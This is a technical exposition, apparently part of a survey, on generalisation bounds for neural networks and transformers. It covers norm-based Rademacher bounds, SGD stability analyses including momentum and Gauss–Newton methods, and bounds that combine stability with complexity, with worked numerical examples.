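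| Bound | Factor | Rotating layers | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peeling | 2^(k−1) Π‖W_j‖_F | 4,096 | 16 |
| Golowich and colleagues | (√(2k ln 2) + 1) Π‖W_j‖_F | 930 | 3.6 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, without constants and logarithms | R_W | 136 | at least 11 |

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use their bound to rescale margins so that networks can be compared, rather than to produce a single number. They report that the product of spectral norms follows the gap between test and training error on an image-recognition network. Golowich and colleagues report no numerical value for their bound.

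### How fast the product grows

The bound of Golowich and colleagues has explicit constants, so we can calculate it. Suppose the hospital trains a network with k layers and one output on 10,000 patients, scales the inputs to length at most 1, and finds that every training patient has a margin (the label times the output) of at least 1. The complexity term is then 2Rad_S(H)/γ, with γ = 1.

| Layers | Every norm 1 | Every norm 1.5 | Every norm 2 | Every norm 3 |
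|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 5.4 | 97 | 5,600 |

A Frobenius norm of 2 is modest. A 16 × 16 layer has that norm if its weights are typically 0.125 in size. Yet with norms of 2, reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 5.4 million patients for the five-layer network and about 9 billion for the ten-layer network.

The first column is also unattainable in practice. A network's output is at most P times the length of the input, so if every norm is 1, only a perfectly aligned network could give a patient a margin of 1. Larger norms are harmless if the margins grow with them. For example, with five layers, norms of 2 and a margin of 10, the term is 0.23.

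As in the case of linear predictors, the hospital can choose the norm limits after training by sharing δ among a series of classes.

### Sharper bounds for feed-forward networks

Later papers use the covering argument more often than the peeling one, because peeling gives bounds that depend on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) considers layers with r nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, so each layer has Frobenius norm √r. The product of these norms then implies that the number of examples needed grows as r^k, where k is the number of layers. For r = 16 and five layers, that is a factor of about a million.

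Their own bounds split each matrix into two parts. The few directions with large singular values form a low-rank matrix with few free parameters, and the remainder has a small Frobenius norm. The bound counts parameters for the first part and uses norms for the second, so it can adapt to each layer.

Others have replaced the norms themselves:

- *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks (2023)* gives a bound with the Frobenius norm of the first layer only, and spectral norms for the rest. It depends on neither width nor input dimension. But for the linear predictors with several outputs on which the proof builds, the number of examples needed is exponential in (norm/accuracy)², and a matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable.
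- *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks (2026)* covers networks with one hidden layer. It measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and uses a path norm, which multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit before adding over units. This is never much larger than the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms, and can be much smaller.
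- *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* replaces terms of the form x with ln(1 + x). In one family of examples with a parameter t, its bound shrinks as √t·e^(−2t) while the spectral-norm bound shrinks as e^(−t). This compares the two bounds, and the true gap could be far below both.

Exponential dependence on depth is still typical of capacity bounds, according to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification (2025)*.

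### Transformers and sequence length

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of T tokens, such as words or parts of words. Each token is a vector of m numbers, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix X. An attention head calculates

softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ) X W_V.

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so every token receives a weighted average of the rows of XW_V. The norm of this average is at most the largest norm among those rows, however many there are. A norm-based bound therefore need not grow with the length of the sequence.

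Some dependence on T can return through the covering numbers, because the approximation must be accurate at every token of every training sequence. Edelman, Goel and colleagues proved a bound in 2022 that depends on T only logarithmically. Trauger and Tewari removed this dependence in 2024 by limiting the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries. If this sum is at most C for an m × m matrix W, then W is a weighted average of the zero matrix and the 2m² matrices with a single nonzero entry of ±C. An average of C²/ε² of these matrices, with repeats allowed, can approximate W to within ε in Frobenius norm. The same approximation works for all token vectors of bounded length, so the covering number does not depend on the number of tokens.

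Both bounds still grow exponentially with depth k. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) writes the leading term of each as (norm limit) × c^k × k^(3/2)/√n, where c depends on the spectral norms. The constant c can be well above 1 even when the norms are not, because an error in one layer changes both the vectors that the next layer averages and the weights in the average. In a version of the argument that Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, the error can grow fivefold per layer when every norm limit and Lipschitz constant is 1. Over eleven later layers, it can grow by a factor of about 49 million.

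### Getting rid of the exponential

Sakai and Imaizumi extend the splitting method of Ledent and colleagues to transformers. Their measure of a matrix is the sum of its singular values raised to a power p between 0 and 2. At p = 0 this is the rank, and at p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. The user may choose p for every matrix after training, because the proof covers a fine grid of values and shares δ among them. With one p and one measure s for all matrices, the leading term is

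s^(1/(p+2)) · c^(kp/(p+2)) · k^((2p+2)/(p+2)) · m^((p+1)/(p+2)) / √n,

apart from logarithms, one of which contains T. At p = 0 the exponential factor disappears. A sharper calculation for this case gives √(rkm/n) for matrices of rank r.

This bound amounts to counting parameters again, despite the apparent large improvement. A matrix of rank r and width m has about 2rm free parameters, so the bound is roughly the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For full-rank matrices it is m√(k/n). For a standard BERT language model, with 12 layers and a width of 768, this is below 1 only with more than 7 million examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. On a set of small trained BERT models, p = 0 was the best choice for every matrix.

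The theorem assumes limits on the spectral norms and a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections, which in real transformers add a layer's input to its output. Sakai and Imaizumi do not evaluate the full bound and say that it is probably vacuous at the sizes they consider.

Other recent work gives bounds that depend explicitly on the number of parameters. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers (2026)* studies the VC dimension of transformers with arbitrary real weights. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, assume that each weight takes one of finitely many values and that some transformer in the class fits the target exactly. An ERM then needs a number of examples proportional to the number of weights divided by the permitted error rate. For a million 16-bit weights and an error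 rate of 10%, the finite-class argument gives a sample size of about 111 million.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, treat transformers that correct errors in transmitted messages. Their bound for a single layer has explicit constants, and the norms appear only inside a logarithm. The main term is

12√((T + (2u + 2)m²) · ln(18√(nm) · A · T²) / n),

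where T is the length of the input sequence, u is the ratio of the hidden layer's width to m, and A combines the norm limits. For a short code with T = 10, m = 32, u = 4 and A = 1, the bound needs about 26 million training examples to fall below 1, the largest possible error rate. The model has only about 10,000 weights.

### A rate of 1/n

Li and colleagues apply offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large values, to bound the excess risk of transformers instead of the gap. For a deep transformer whose final output is normalised, an exact ERM has expected excess risk of at most

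(4κ(b + b_w)/n) · (1 + ln N(u)) + 8κu,

plus an approximation error. Here κ is the Lipschitz constant of the excess loss, b and b_w limit the target and the final weights, and N(u) is the covering number at scale u. If ln N(u) grows only as ln(1/u), setting u = 1/n gives a rate of ln(n)/n.

This holds for transformers whose matrices have limited rank. Li and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the covering number grows with the rank alone. In the corresponding result of Sakai and Imaizumi, it grows with rank times width. Using their result would keep the rate but make the bound larger by a factor of about m.

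Their version with norm limits is less certain, because the theorem appears to take a logarithm twice. The covering lemma already bounds ln N(u) by a multiple of 1/u². Without the second logarithm, the best u and the resulting bound are both of order n^(−1/3), which is worse than 1/√n.

The proof also assumes that, for every input, the best transformer's loss, averaged over the label, is no higher than any other transformer's. This is true if the best transformer in the class is also the best possible predictor, but not in general. Li and colleagues give no numerical values for their bounds.

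### The cost of positional encoding

Plain attention doesn't use the order of the tokens, so transformers usually add a vector for each position, called the positional encoding. He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, study how learning these vectors affects generalisation. They analyse a one-layer transformer that receives a prompt with t solved examples of a linear regression problem and must predict the answer to another. Each of the n training prompts has its own regression problem, with Gaussian inputs of dimension d and no noise.

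Without positional encoding, the complexity bound shrinks as √(ln t/(nt)), where t is the prompt length. Learned encodings add C√(d/n), where C limits how far they can move the linear rule that the transformer effectively applies. This is the usual complexity of linear predictors with norm at most C and inputs of typical length √d. The added term doesn't depend on t, so it dominates when prompts are long.

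The first term depends on an assumption that cannot hold for a model of realistic size. He and Xing require that two different settings of the weights always give different linear rules, with the distance between the rules at least proportional to the distance between the weights. By their formula, more than a million weights determine a rule with five coefficients in their simulation, so many different settings must give the same rule. The added term avoids this assumption but requires knowing C. It is also an upper limit, so it cannot show that encodings widen the gap.

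The simulation gives better evidence for that. He and Xing trained on 309 prompts, with six random seeds for each configuration, and measured a larger gap with learned encodings at every prompt length. They had multiplied the encodings' usual starting values by 25, which may have enlarged the effect. Rotary encodings, which have no learned parameters, gave about the same gap as no encoding. He and Xing compare these measurements with the direction the theory predicts and do not calculate the bound.

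### Where small norms would have to come from

All the norm-based bounds are small only if the weights are small compared with the margin, and none of the theorems shows that training produces such weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky say the missing piece is an analysis showing that stochastic gradient descent finds networks with large margins. Golowich and colleagues say their assumption that the product of norms stays constant is quite restrictive in practice.

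A network's norms are large even before training. A common initialisation for a ReLU layer with m inputs and m outputs draws each weight at random with variance 2/m. For m = 1,000, the Frobenius norm is about 45 and the spectral norm about 2.8. Over ten layers, the spectral norms multiply to roughly 33,000. Such a layer nevertheless leaves the length of a typical input almost unchanged, because few inputs lie near the direction that the layer stretches most. Using the initial weights as the reference matrices M_j makes the sum in the spectral complexity small, but not the product in front of it.

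In the experiments of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the norms kept growing during training, although the normalised margins stabilised. Norms can also grow with the number of training examples, so even a bound that divides by √n may get worse as data accumulates. The hospital could prevent this by shrinking, after each training step, any layer whose norm exceeds a fixed limit. The theorem would then hold with the chosen limits, but the network might no longer fit the patients with a useful margin.

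## Stability bounds for gradient descent and its variants

Unlike the norm-based proofs for networks, a stability proof can follow training one step at a time.

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD starts from some weights w_1. At step t it draws one training example at random and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on that example fastest:

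w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z_{i_t}).

Here i_t is the index of the example drawn and η_t is the step size. A pass over the data is n steps, and practitioners often take many passes. The classical theory of SGD covers only a single pass, because it assumes that each step uses a fresh draw from D.

### Two runs that differ in one record

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares two runs of SGD on samples that differ in a single example. Both runs draw the same indices and start from the same weights, so the distance *a* between their weights is initially 0.

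Suppose a step draws an example that the samples share. If the loss is convex and s-smooth, the two gradients g and g′ satisfy (w − w′)·(g − g′) ≥ ‖g − g′‖²/s. After the step, the squared distance between the runs is therefore

a² − 2η(w − w′)·(g − g′) + η²‖g − g′‖² ≤ a² − η(2/s − η)‖g − g′‖².

If η is at most 2/s, the runs do not move apart.

With probability 1/n, the step instead draws the example on which the samples differ. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2Lη_t/n per step. Adding up T steps and multiplying by L gives

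γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ η_t.

Here γ limits the change in loss averaged over SGD's random choices, which is enough for an expected bound on the gap.

Suppose the hospital trains a linear classifier on its 10,000 records with logistic loss, for which L = 1 and s = 1/4. The proof holds for any step size up to 8. With η = 0.01, γ is at most 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. After 35 passes the bound is 0.7, which is useless because the untrained classifier w = 0 has a loss of 0.69.

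For convex, smooth losses, the SGD stability bound (2L²/n)Σₜηₜ has the same form as the bound 2L²/(λn) for regularised ERM, with the sum of the step sizes in place of 1/λ. With n = 10,000 examples, one pass at η = 0.01 gives the same bound as a penalty of λ = 0.01.

A linear loss attains the bound. Let the examples be random unit vectors with mean zero, and let the loss be −L(w·z). Each draw of z adds ηLz to the weights. If one sample contains z where the other contains −z, each draw of that example moves the runs exactly 2ηL further apart. The expected generalisation gap is L²ηT/n, half the stability bound, because each training example is drawn T/n times on average and the weights are uncorrelated with a fresh example.

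### How long to train

A run of zero steps is perfectly stable, so the hospital has to weigh stability against training error. Suppose the weights that minimise the training risk lie at distance D from the start. A classical result bounds the training risk of the average of SGD's weights at D²/(2ηT) + L²η/2 above the minimum. Averaging also halves the stability bound, to L²ηT/n. With the best step size, the expected excess risk is at most

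(DL/√n) √(2 + n/T).

For D = 5 and L = 1, this bound is 0.087 after one pass and 0.072 after ten, and it never falls below 0.071. The regularised learner and the norm-limited ERM both had a bound of 0.1 for best weights of norm 5. The classical one-pass theory gives 0.05, but it does not apply to a second pass.

Extra passes over the data help little because the step size must shrink almost in proportion. The best η is 0.029 for one pass and 0.0035 for ten, so the sum of the step sizes rises only from 289 to 345.

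Strong convexity removes the dependence on time. If every loss curves upwards by at least λ, a step with η ≤ 1/s on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηλ. The expected distance then settles where this shrinkage balances the growth of 2ηL/n, at 2L/(λn) or below. The result is

γ ≤ 2L²/(λn)

for any number of steps, the same formula as for the exact minimiser. Since the slope of a strongly convex loss has no limit far from its minimum, SGD must move the weights back into a fixed ball after each step, and L is the steepest slope inside that ball.

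### Without convexity

Because the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, the gradients on a shared example may push two runs in opposite directions and move them apart. Smoothness limits the growth of the distance between them to a factor of 1 + ηs per step, but this factor can be large. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They estimated L at about 79 and s at about 1,692 from the largest gradients and curvatures seen during training. With η = 0.01, the distance could then grow by a factor of up to about 18 at every step.

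Hardt and colleagues keep the growth under control by shrinking the steps as η_t ≤ c/t. They also use the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws the differing example. The chance that it does so within t_0 steps is at most t_0/n, and in that case they allow the loss to change by its full range, here 1. Otherwise the runs are identical until step t_0. After that, the distance grows by a factor of at most about (T/t_0)^(sc), so

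γ ≤ t_0/n + (2L²/(s(n − 1))) (T/t_0)^(sc).

Write q = sc. With a suitable choice of t_0, this becomes

γ ≤ (1 + 1/q)/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1)).

When q is large, the exponent on T is close to 1 and the bound is close to T/n, which is useless after one pass. The exponent is small only if c is well below 1/s. The table uses the constants from the MNIST network and the 60,000 MNIST training images.

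| c | Exponent on T | Bound after 1 pass | Bound after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 6.6 |

In the first row, the steps in the first pass add up to only 0.012, and the next nine passes together add 0.002. Training that moves the weights so little may never reach a low training error.

Several common practices lower the bound. Clipping gradients caps L, and dropout, which sets random parts of each update to zero, has a similar effect. Weight decay of strength λ replaces s with s − λ, but a typical λ of 0.0001 hardly changes an s of 1,692.

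Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one random example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the proof allows exponential growth, so the bounds are pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error in most cases. The distance could grow much faster when SGD used the differing example at the first step, which fits the argument that SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws that example.

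### Losses with corners

The hinge loss has a corner where the margin equals 1. If a training example shared by both runs has a margin below 1 in one run and above 1 in the other, its gradient step changes only the first run's weights, so the proof for smooth losses fails.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, recover a weaker bound. Convexity still guarantees that (w − w′)·(g − g′) is never negative, so a shared example raises the squared distance by at most η²‖g − g′‖² ≤ 4L²η². Over T steps, this amounts to a distance of at most 2Lη√T. With the effect of the differing example included, the expected distance is at most

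4L(η√T + ηT/n).

For L = 1, η = 0.01 and one pass over 10,000 records, the bound on the distance between the two weight vectors is 4.04. This is useless if the weights must stay in a ball of radius 1, because they can then never be more than 2 apart. For a smooth loss, the bound is 0.02.

Bassily and colleagues also prove that the order of this bound is the best possible when there are enough parameters. Their proof uses a loss that is the largest of many linear functions, plus a slight slope that depends on a single example. That slope moves one run off the starting point and into a sequence of steps, each at a right angle to the weights so far. After T such steps, the run is about η√T from where it started, while the other run has not moved. For smooth convex losses, they report that a 2018 lower bound from Chen and colleagues matches the order ηT/n.

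Taking more, smaller steps restores a useful guarantee. With n² steps and η of order n^(−3/2), the η√T and ηT/n terms and the training error are all of order 1/√n. The hospital would need 10,000 passes instead of one, and with L = 1 and a ball of radius 1, the bound on excess risk would be 0.04. The classical theory guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01 after a single pass at η = 0.01, where the stability bound is vacuous. Uniform stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small excess risk.

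SGD can avoid the n² steps even when the loss is not fully smooth. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) studies losses whose gradients at w and w′ differ by at most a constant times ‖w − w′‖^α. The hinge loss has α = 0 and smooth losses have α = 1. When α is at least 1/2, SGD reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n in about n steps. The hinge loss raised to the power 1.5 meets this condition, with α = 1/2.

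### Full-batch gradient descent

Gradient descent (GD) averages the gradient over all n examples at every step, so one step takes as much computation as a full pass of SGD. For a smooth convex loss, its stability after T steps of constant size η is also of order ηT/n, and its training error is of order 1/T. Hardt and colleagues conclude that about √n steps give a generalisation bound of order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, that is 100 steps and a million gradient calculations, compared with 10,000 for SGD.

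The difference is larger for losses with corners. Amir, Koren and Livni proved in 2021 that GD, run for as many steps as SGD needs, can overfit so badly that its excess risk does not shrink as n grows. On some problems GD needs on the order of n² steps to match SGD's excess risk of order 1/√n, and an upper bound by Bassily and colleagues shows that this many steps is also enough. For the hospital this means up to a trillion gradient calculations, and adding a penalty essentially does not help.

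The problems constructed in that proof need a very large number of parameters d. In 2024, Schliserman, Sherman and Koren constructed one with d of order n², on which GD with its standard settings reaches low training error but large excess risk. On such problems, standard GD needs at least on the order of √d training examples to learn anything useful, while the number one-pass SGD needs does not depend on d.

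For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable form of stability for gradient descent. The method uses every example at the first step, so two runs whose training sets differ in one example have different parameters from the start.

### Replacing the worst-case constants

The Lipschitz constant L can be large or infinite even for simple losses. For squared loss, L is 12 if the weights stay in a ball of radius 5, and infinite if the weights are unbounded.

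Lei and Ying replace L with a quantity that depends on the training risk. A nonnegative, s-smooth loss satisfies ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2sℓ, so its gradient is small wherever the loss is small. For squared loss, s is 2, so at a training risk of 0.01 the root-mean-square gradient is at most 0.2 instead of 12.

This works only on average over the data, because one badly fitted patient can still have a large gradient. Lei and Ying use the mean squared distance between the weights, ε², averaged over samples and over the replaced example. The expected gap is then at most

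sε²/2 + ε√(2s · R_S),

where R_S is the expected training risk of the learned model. For convex losses, they bound ε itself by the training risks along the whole run. If some model has zero population risk, about n steps of constant size give an excess risk of order 1/n. Otherwise the rate is 1/√n. The worst-case bound gives at best 1/√n in both cases, because it does not improve as the training error falls.

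Their stability proof also works when individual losses are non-convex, provided that the average loss over the training sample is convex and the gradients are bounded. This covers some methods that train a classifier to maximise AUC one example at a time, but not neural networks in general, whose average loss is not convex.

Kuzborskij and Lampert take account of the starting point. For convex losses and steps of c/√t, their on-average stability is of order

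√(c(R(w_1) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where R* is the lowest possible risk and σ measures the noise in the gradients. The first part vanishes if training starts at the best model. The corresponding worst-case bound is of order √T/n wherever training starts. If the hospital has several models trained on other diseases, this suggests starting from the one with the lowest risk on its own records.

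For non-convex losses, they replace s in the exponent with the average curvature near the starting point, plus terms for the starting risk and the gradient noise. On the MNIST network, this made the bound about ten times smaller than the worst-case one. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/(4(2s ln T)²), which is below 10⁻⁹ for s = 1,692 and a thousand steps. The calculation used c = 0.001, so it illustrates the formula but is not a guaranteed bound for that run. The proof covers only a single pass over the data.

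### Momentum

SGD with momentum keeps part of its previous movement at each step:

m_t = βm_{t−1} + ∇ℓ(w_t, z_{i_t}), w_{t+1} = w_t − ηm_t.

A common choice is β = 0.9. Hardt and colleagues suggested that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, show that for smooth convex losses the harm is limited. For any fixed β below 1 and steps of at most (1 − β)²/(s(1 + β)(3 − β)), the mean squared distance between two runs after t steps is at most

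[2(1 + β)²/(1 − β)³ + t/((1 − β)²n)] · (8e·sη²/n) · Σ R_S(w_k),

where the sum runs over the expected training risks at each step and e is Euler's number. No Lipschitz constant appears.

At β = 0, this is a bound for ordinary SGD. For the same η and training risks, the limit on the root-mean-square distance after ten passes is 26 times larger at β = 0.9 than at β = 0. Momentum also multiplies the total effect of each gradient by about 1/(1 − β) = 10. If the hospital divides η by 10 to compensate, the limit is only 2.6 times larger than for SGD with the original η after ten passes, and 3% larger after a thousand. With suitable step sizes and a run of order n/(1 − β) steps or more, the excess risk is of order 1/√n, as for SGD.

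This does not extend to every kind of momentum. Nesterov's method calculates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, and its momentum usually rises towards 1 during training. Attia and Koren construct a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of full-batch Nesterov momentum worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Lei and colleagues prove that, for the stochastic version, the distance between runs grows at most polynomially, whatever the momentum schedule. The results are compatible because the exponential growth occurs in a full-batch method on a worst-case pair of datasets, while the polynomial bound applies to an average over random draws.

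### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Proofs for non-convex losses need step sizes of order 1/t because the growth factors multiply to about exp(sΣη_t), which is polynomial in T only if the step sizes sum to order ln T. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, allow larger steps by tracking only the direction of the weights.

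A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H. A ReLU network with H layers and no constant terms has this property, and a network with more layers can have it if the others normalise their weights. Only the direction of the weights affects a two-class prediction, and a step of size η changes that direction as much as a step of size

η‖w‖^(H−2)

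would on weights of length 1.

Ma and colleagues use the loss max(0, −y × output), which shrinks the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. With H = 3, the norm can fall as 1/√t. Steps of order 1/√t then change the weights' direction only as much as steps of order 1/t, so the earlier stability argument applies. In an experiment with ResNet-18 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, steps of order 1/√t also gave faster training and higher test accuracy than steps of order 1/t.

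The mechanism depends on the weights shrinking, but in the experiments of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky the norms grew during training. When H = 3 and the norm is above 1, the formula gives an effective step larger than η, unless the slope of the loss falls enough to compensate.

The labels must also be noisy, and the training loss must stay above half the lowest achievable population loss, with both losses measured using weights of length 1. A network that memorises noisy labels violates the second condition. Ma and colleagues prove that such a limit on fit is necessary, because if the training loss falls below that level, the generalisation gap is at least half the lowest population loss.

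The bound grows as T^(m/(m+1))/n, where T is the number of steps and m depends on the smoothness and range of the loss. In the paper's two-parameter example, m is at least 34. Ignoring constants, the bound is then below 1 only for fewer than about n^1.03 steps, or 1.3 passes over the data when n is 10,000.

### Gauss–Newton and adaptive methods

SGD uses only the slope of the loss. Gauss–Newton methods also estimate its curvature and take longer steps in flat directions. They build a matrix from the gradients of the network's predictions, add a damping term to keep the steps from becoming too long, and multiply each loss gradient by the inverse of the result.

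This complicates the comparison of two runs, because once they have drawn the differing example, their matrices differ and even a shared example changes their weights differently. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds this effect for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, where the gradients of the predictions hardly change. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU. The gradients on different training examples must also remain linearly independent, which Cayci says holds for widths of order n² ln n, where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, n² ln n is about 900 million units per layer.

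In the favourable case, the stability after T steps is of order T/n + √T/m^(1/4), where n is the number of training records and m is the width. Ignoring constants and the batch size, the first term is 0.01 for 100 steps on 10,000 records, but the second is that small only if the width is at least 10¹².

The favourable case also requires the accumulated matrix to have curvature in every direction of parameter space. A batch of B examples adds at most B directions per step, so for a network with p parameters this takes at least p/B steps. At the width of order n² ln n, T/n is already above 1 by then. A large damping factor gives stability without this condition, but the training error then does not go to zero.

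Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients. This creates the same difficulty, since two runs with different histories scale a shared gradient differently. Cayci leaves adaptive-gradient methods, which include Adam, to future work.

### The assumptions compared with practice

The table lists each result's assumptions and the order of its bound. For results that bound only the distance between weights, it gives that bound.

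| Result | Loss | Training | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, convex | convex, smooth, L-Lipschitz | η ≤ 2/s | L²ηT/n |
| Hardt and colleagues, strongly convex | also curvature λ | η ≤ 1/s, weights in a ball | L²/(λn) |
| Bassily and colleagues | convex, L-Lipschitz | any constant step | distance L(η√T + ηT/n) |
| Lei and Ying | convex, smooth | η ≤ 2/s | average distance Σ η_t√(s·R_S(w_t))/n |
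| Lei and colleagues | convex, smooth | momentum β, η up to order (1 − β)²/s | at most (1 − β)^(−3/2) times that of SGD |
| Hardt and colleagues, non-convex | smooth, L-Lipschitz, bounded | steps c/t | T^(q/(q+1))/n, with q = sc |
| Kuzborskij and Lampert, non-convex | also slowly changing curvature | steps c/t, one pass | as above, with curvature at the start in place of s |
| Ma and colleagues | homogeneous network, noisy labels | some steps of order 1/√t for H = 3, no memorising | T^(m/(m+1))/n |
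| Cayci | very wide, smooth network | weights near the start | T/n + √T/m^(1/4) |

Large networks have a non-convex loss, and they often train for many passes with steps much larger than 1/t. The convex results allow many passes and large steps but do not apply to these networks. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues allow many passes only if the steps are tiny, and Kuzborskij and Lampert allow only one pass. Ma and colleagues allow larger steps but exclude networks that fit noisy labels exactly, and Cayci's result requires networks far wider than those in use.

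Other proofs allow constant step sizes for non-convex losses by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum. Ma and colleagues consider this assumption restrictive and difficult to relax. Some authors instead bound the difference between the gradients of the training and population risks, but Ma and colleagues note that these results typically do not extend to several passes over the data. A small difference in gradients also does not by itself limit the difference in error rates.

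## Proofs that combine stability and Rademacher complexity

Suppose the hospital trains a network by SGD, saves the weights after every step, and deploys the saved version that makes the fewest mistakes on the training records. The class of all possible weight settings is too large for a useful Rademacher bound. A stability bound on the final weights is not enough, because changing one record can change which version is deployed. The bound should instead cover the set of models that training could plausibly have reached on these data.

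Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, write the typical bound for such a set in the form

largest gap in the set ≲ √((size of the set + its dependence on the sample + ln(1/δ))/n).

Stability can replace the dependence term, which is usually a kind of mutual information that can be infinite and that nobody can calculate for practical optimisers.

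### A small ball around the average model

As in the comparison of linear predictors, let a be the most that replacing one record can move the learned weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned weights are within r = a√(2n ln(2/δ)) of their average over samples. Liu and colleagues prove this by revealing the records one at a time and tracking the expected final weights given the records so far. Each new record changes this expectation by at most a, and the change averages to zero given the earlier records. Once all n records are revealed, the expectation equals the learned weights. Because the changes partly cancel, as in a random walk, the expectation typically moves by about a√n in total rather than na.

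The centre of this ball depends on the learner and the distribution D, but not on the sample. The ball is therefore a class fixed in advance, so the main Rademacher theorem applies to it even though its centre is unknown.

Its complexity follows from the calculation for linear predictors. Write any w in the ball as the centre plus a vector v of length at most r. The centre contributes nothing, because its correlation with random signs averages to zero. The vectors v form an ordinary linear class of radius r, so for inputs of length at most 1 the complexity is at most

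r/√n = a√(2 ln(2/δ)).

The √n cancels, so the Rademacher complexity of the ball is of the same order as the stability. Applying contraction and adding the usual confidence term then gives the high-probability bound used in the comparison of linear predictors.

For the support vector machine with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 records, a is 0.002. With 97.5% probability the weights lie in a ball of radius 0.59, whereas the penalty alone guarantees only that their norm is below 4.5. Using the smaller ball reduces the Rademacher complexity from 0.045 to 0.006.

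Most of the resulting bound is the confidence term, which Liu and colleagues can shrink when the training risk is small. For any number k > 1 chosen in advance, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R(w) ≤ (k/(k − 1))·R_S(w) + 8La√(2 ln(2/δ)) + (6k + 8)M ln(1/δ)/(3n).

With a million records, λ = 0.1 and k = 10, this limits the population risk to 1.11 times the training risk plus 0.0009. The ordinary bound is the training risk plus 0.0076, so the new one is tighter if the training risk is below about 0.06.

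The cancellation depends on the predictor being linear. For a general loss that is L-Lipschitz in d weights, the complexity of the same ball can be of order La√d, or La√n if there are more weights than examples. For a large network, the √n therefore does not cancel, and the result is no better than the 2002 stability bound.

### Classes that depend on the sample

Many learners use the same data twice. The hospital might use its records to learn how to condense a thousand lab values into ten features, then search for the classifier on those features that best fits the same records. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) models such learners as working in two stages. The learner first uses the sample S to fix a hypothesis set H_S, then picks a hypothesis from H_S by any method.

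The sets H_S have hypothesis set stability β if, whenever one example in S is replaced, every hypothesis in the old set has a counterpart in the new set whose loss differs by at most β at every point. A class fixed in advance has β = 0. If H_S contains only the learner's output, the definition reduces to uniform stability.

For losses between 0 and 1, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H_S satisfies

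R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2Rad*(H) + (1 + 2nβ)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes the training average by at most 1/n, and replacing H_S with the new sample's hypothesis set changes the largest gap by at most 2β.

Rad* is a modified Rademacher complexity. In the ghost-sample proof, swapping an example with its ghost leaves a fixed class unchanged, but it changes a hypothesis set that the learner builds from the sample. For each pattern of random signs, Rad* therefore takes the supremum over the set that the learner would build from the correspondingly swapped sample.

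With the nearest-neighbour rule and coin-toss diagnoses, a ghost record whose sign is −1 has been swapped into the training sample, so the rule predicts it perfectly. If the sign is +1, the rule has not seen the record and its average loss on it is 1/2. The average of sign times loss is therefore 1/4, so 2Rad* is 1/2, which is the rule's generalisation gap. This equality holds for any learner whose set has a single member, so a bound on Rad* for such a learner has to come from stability.

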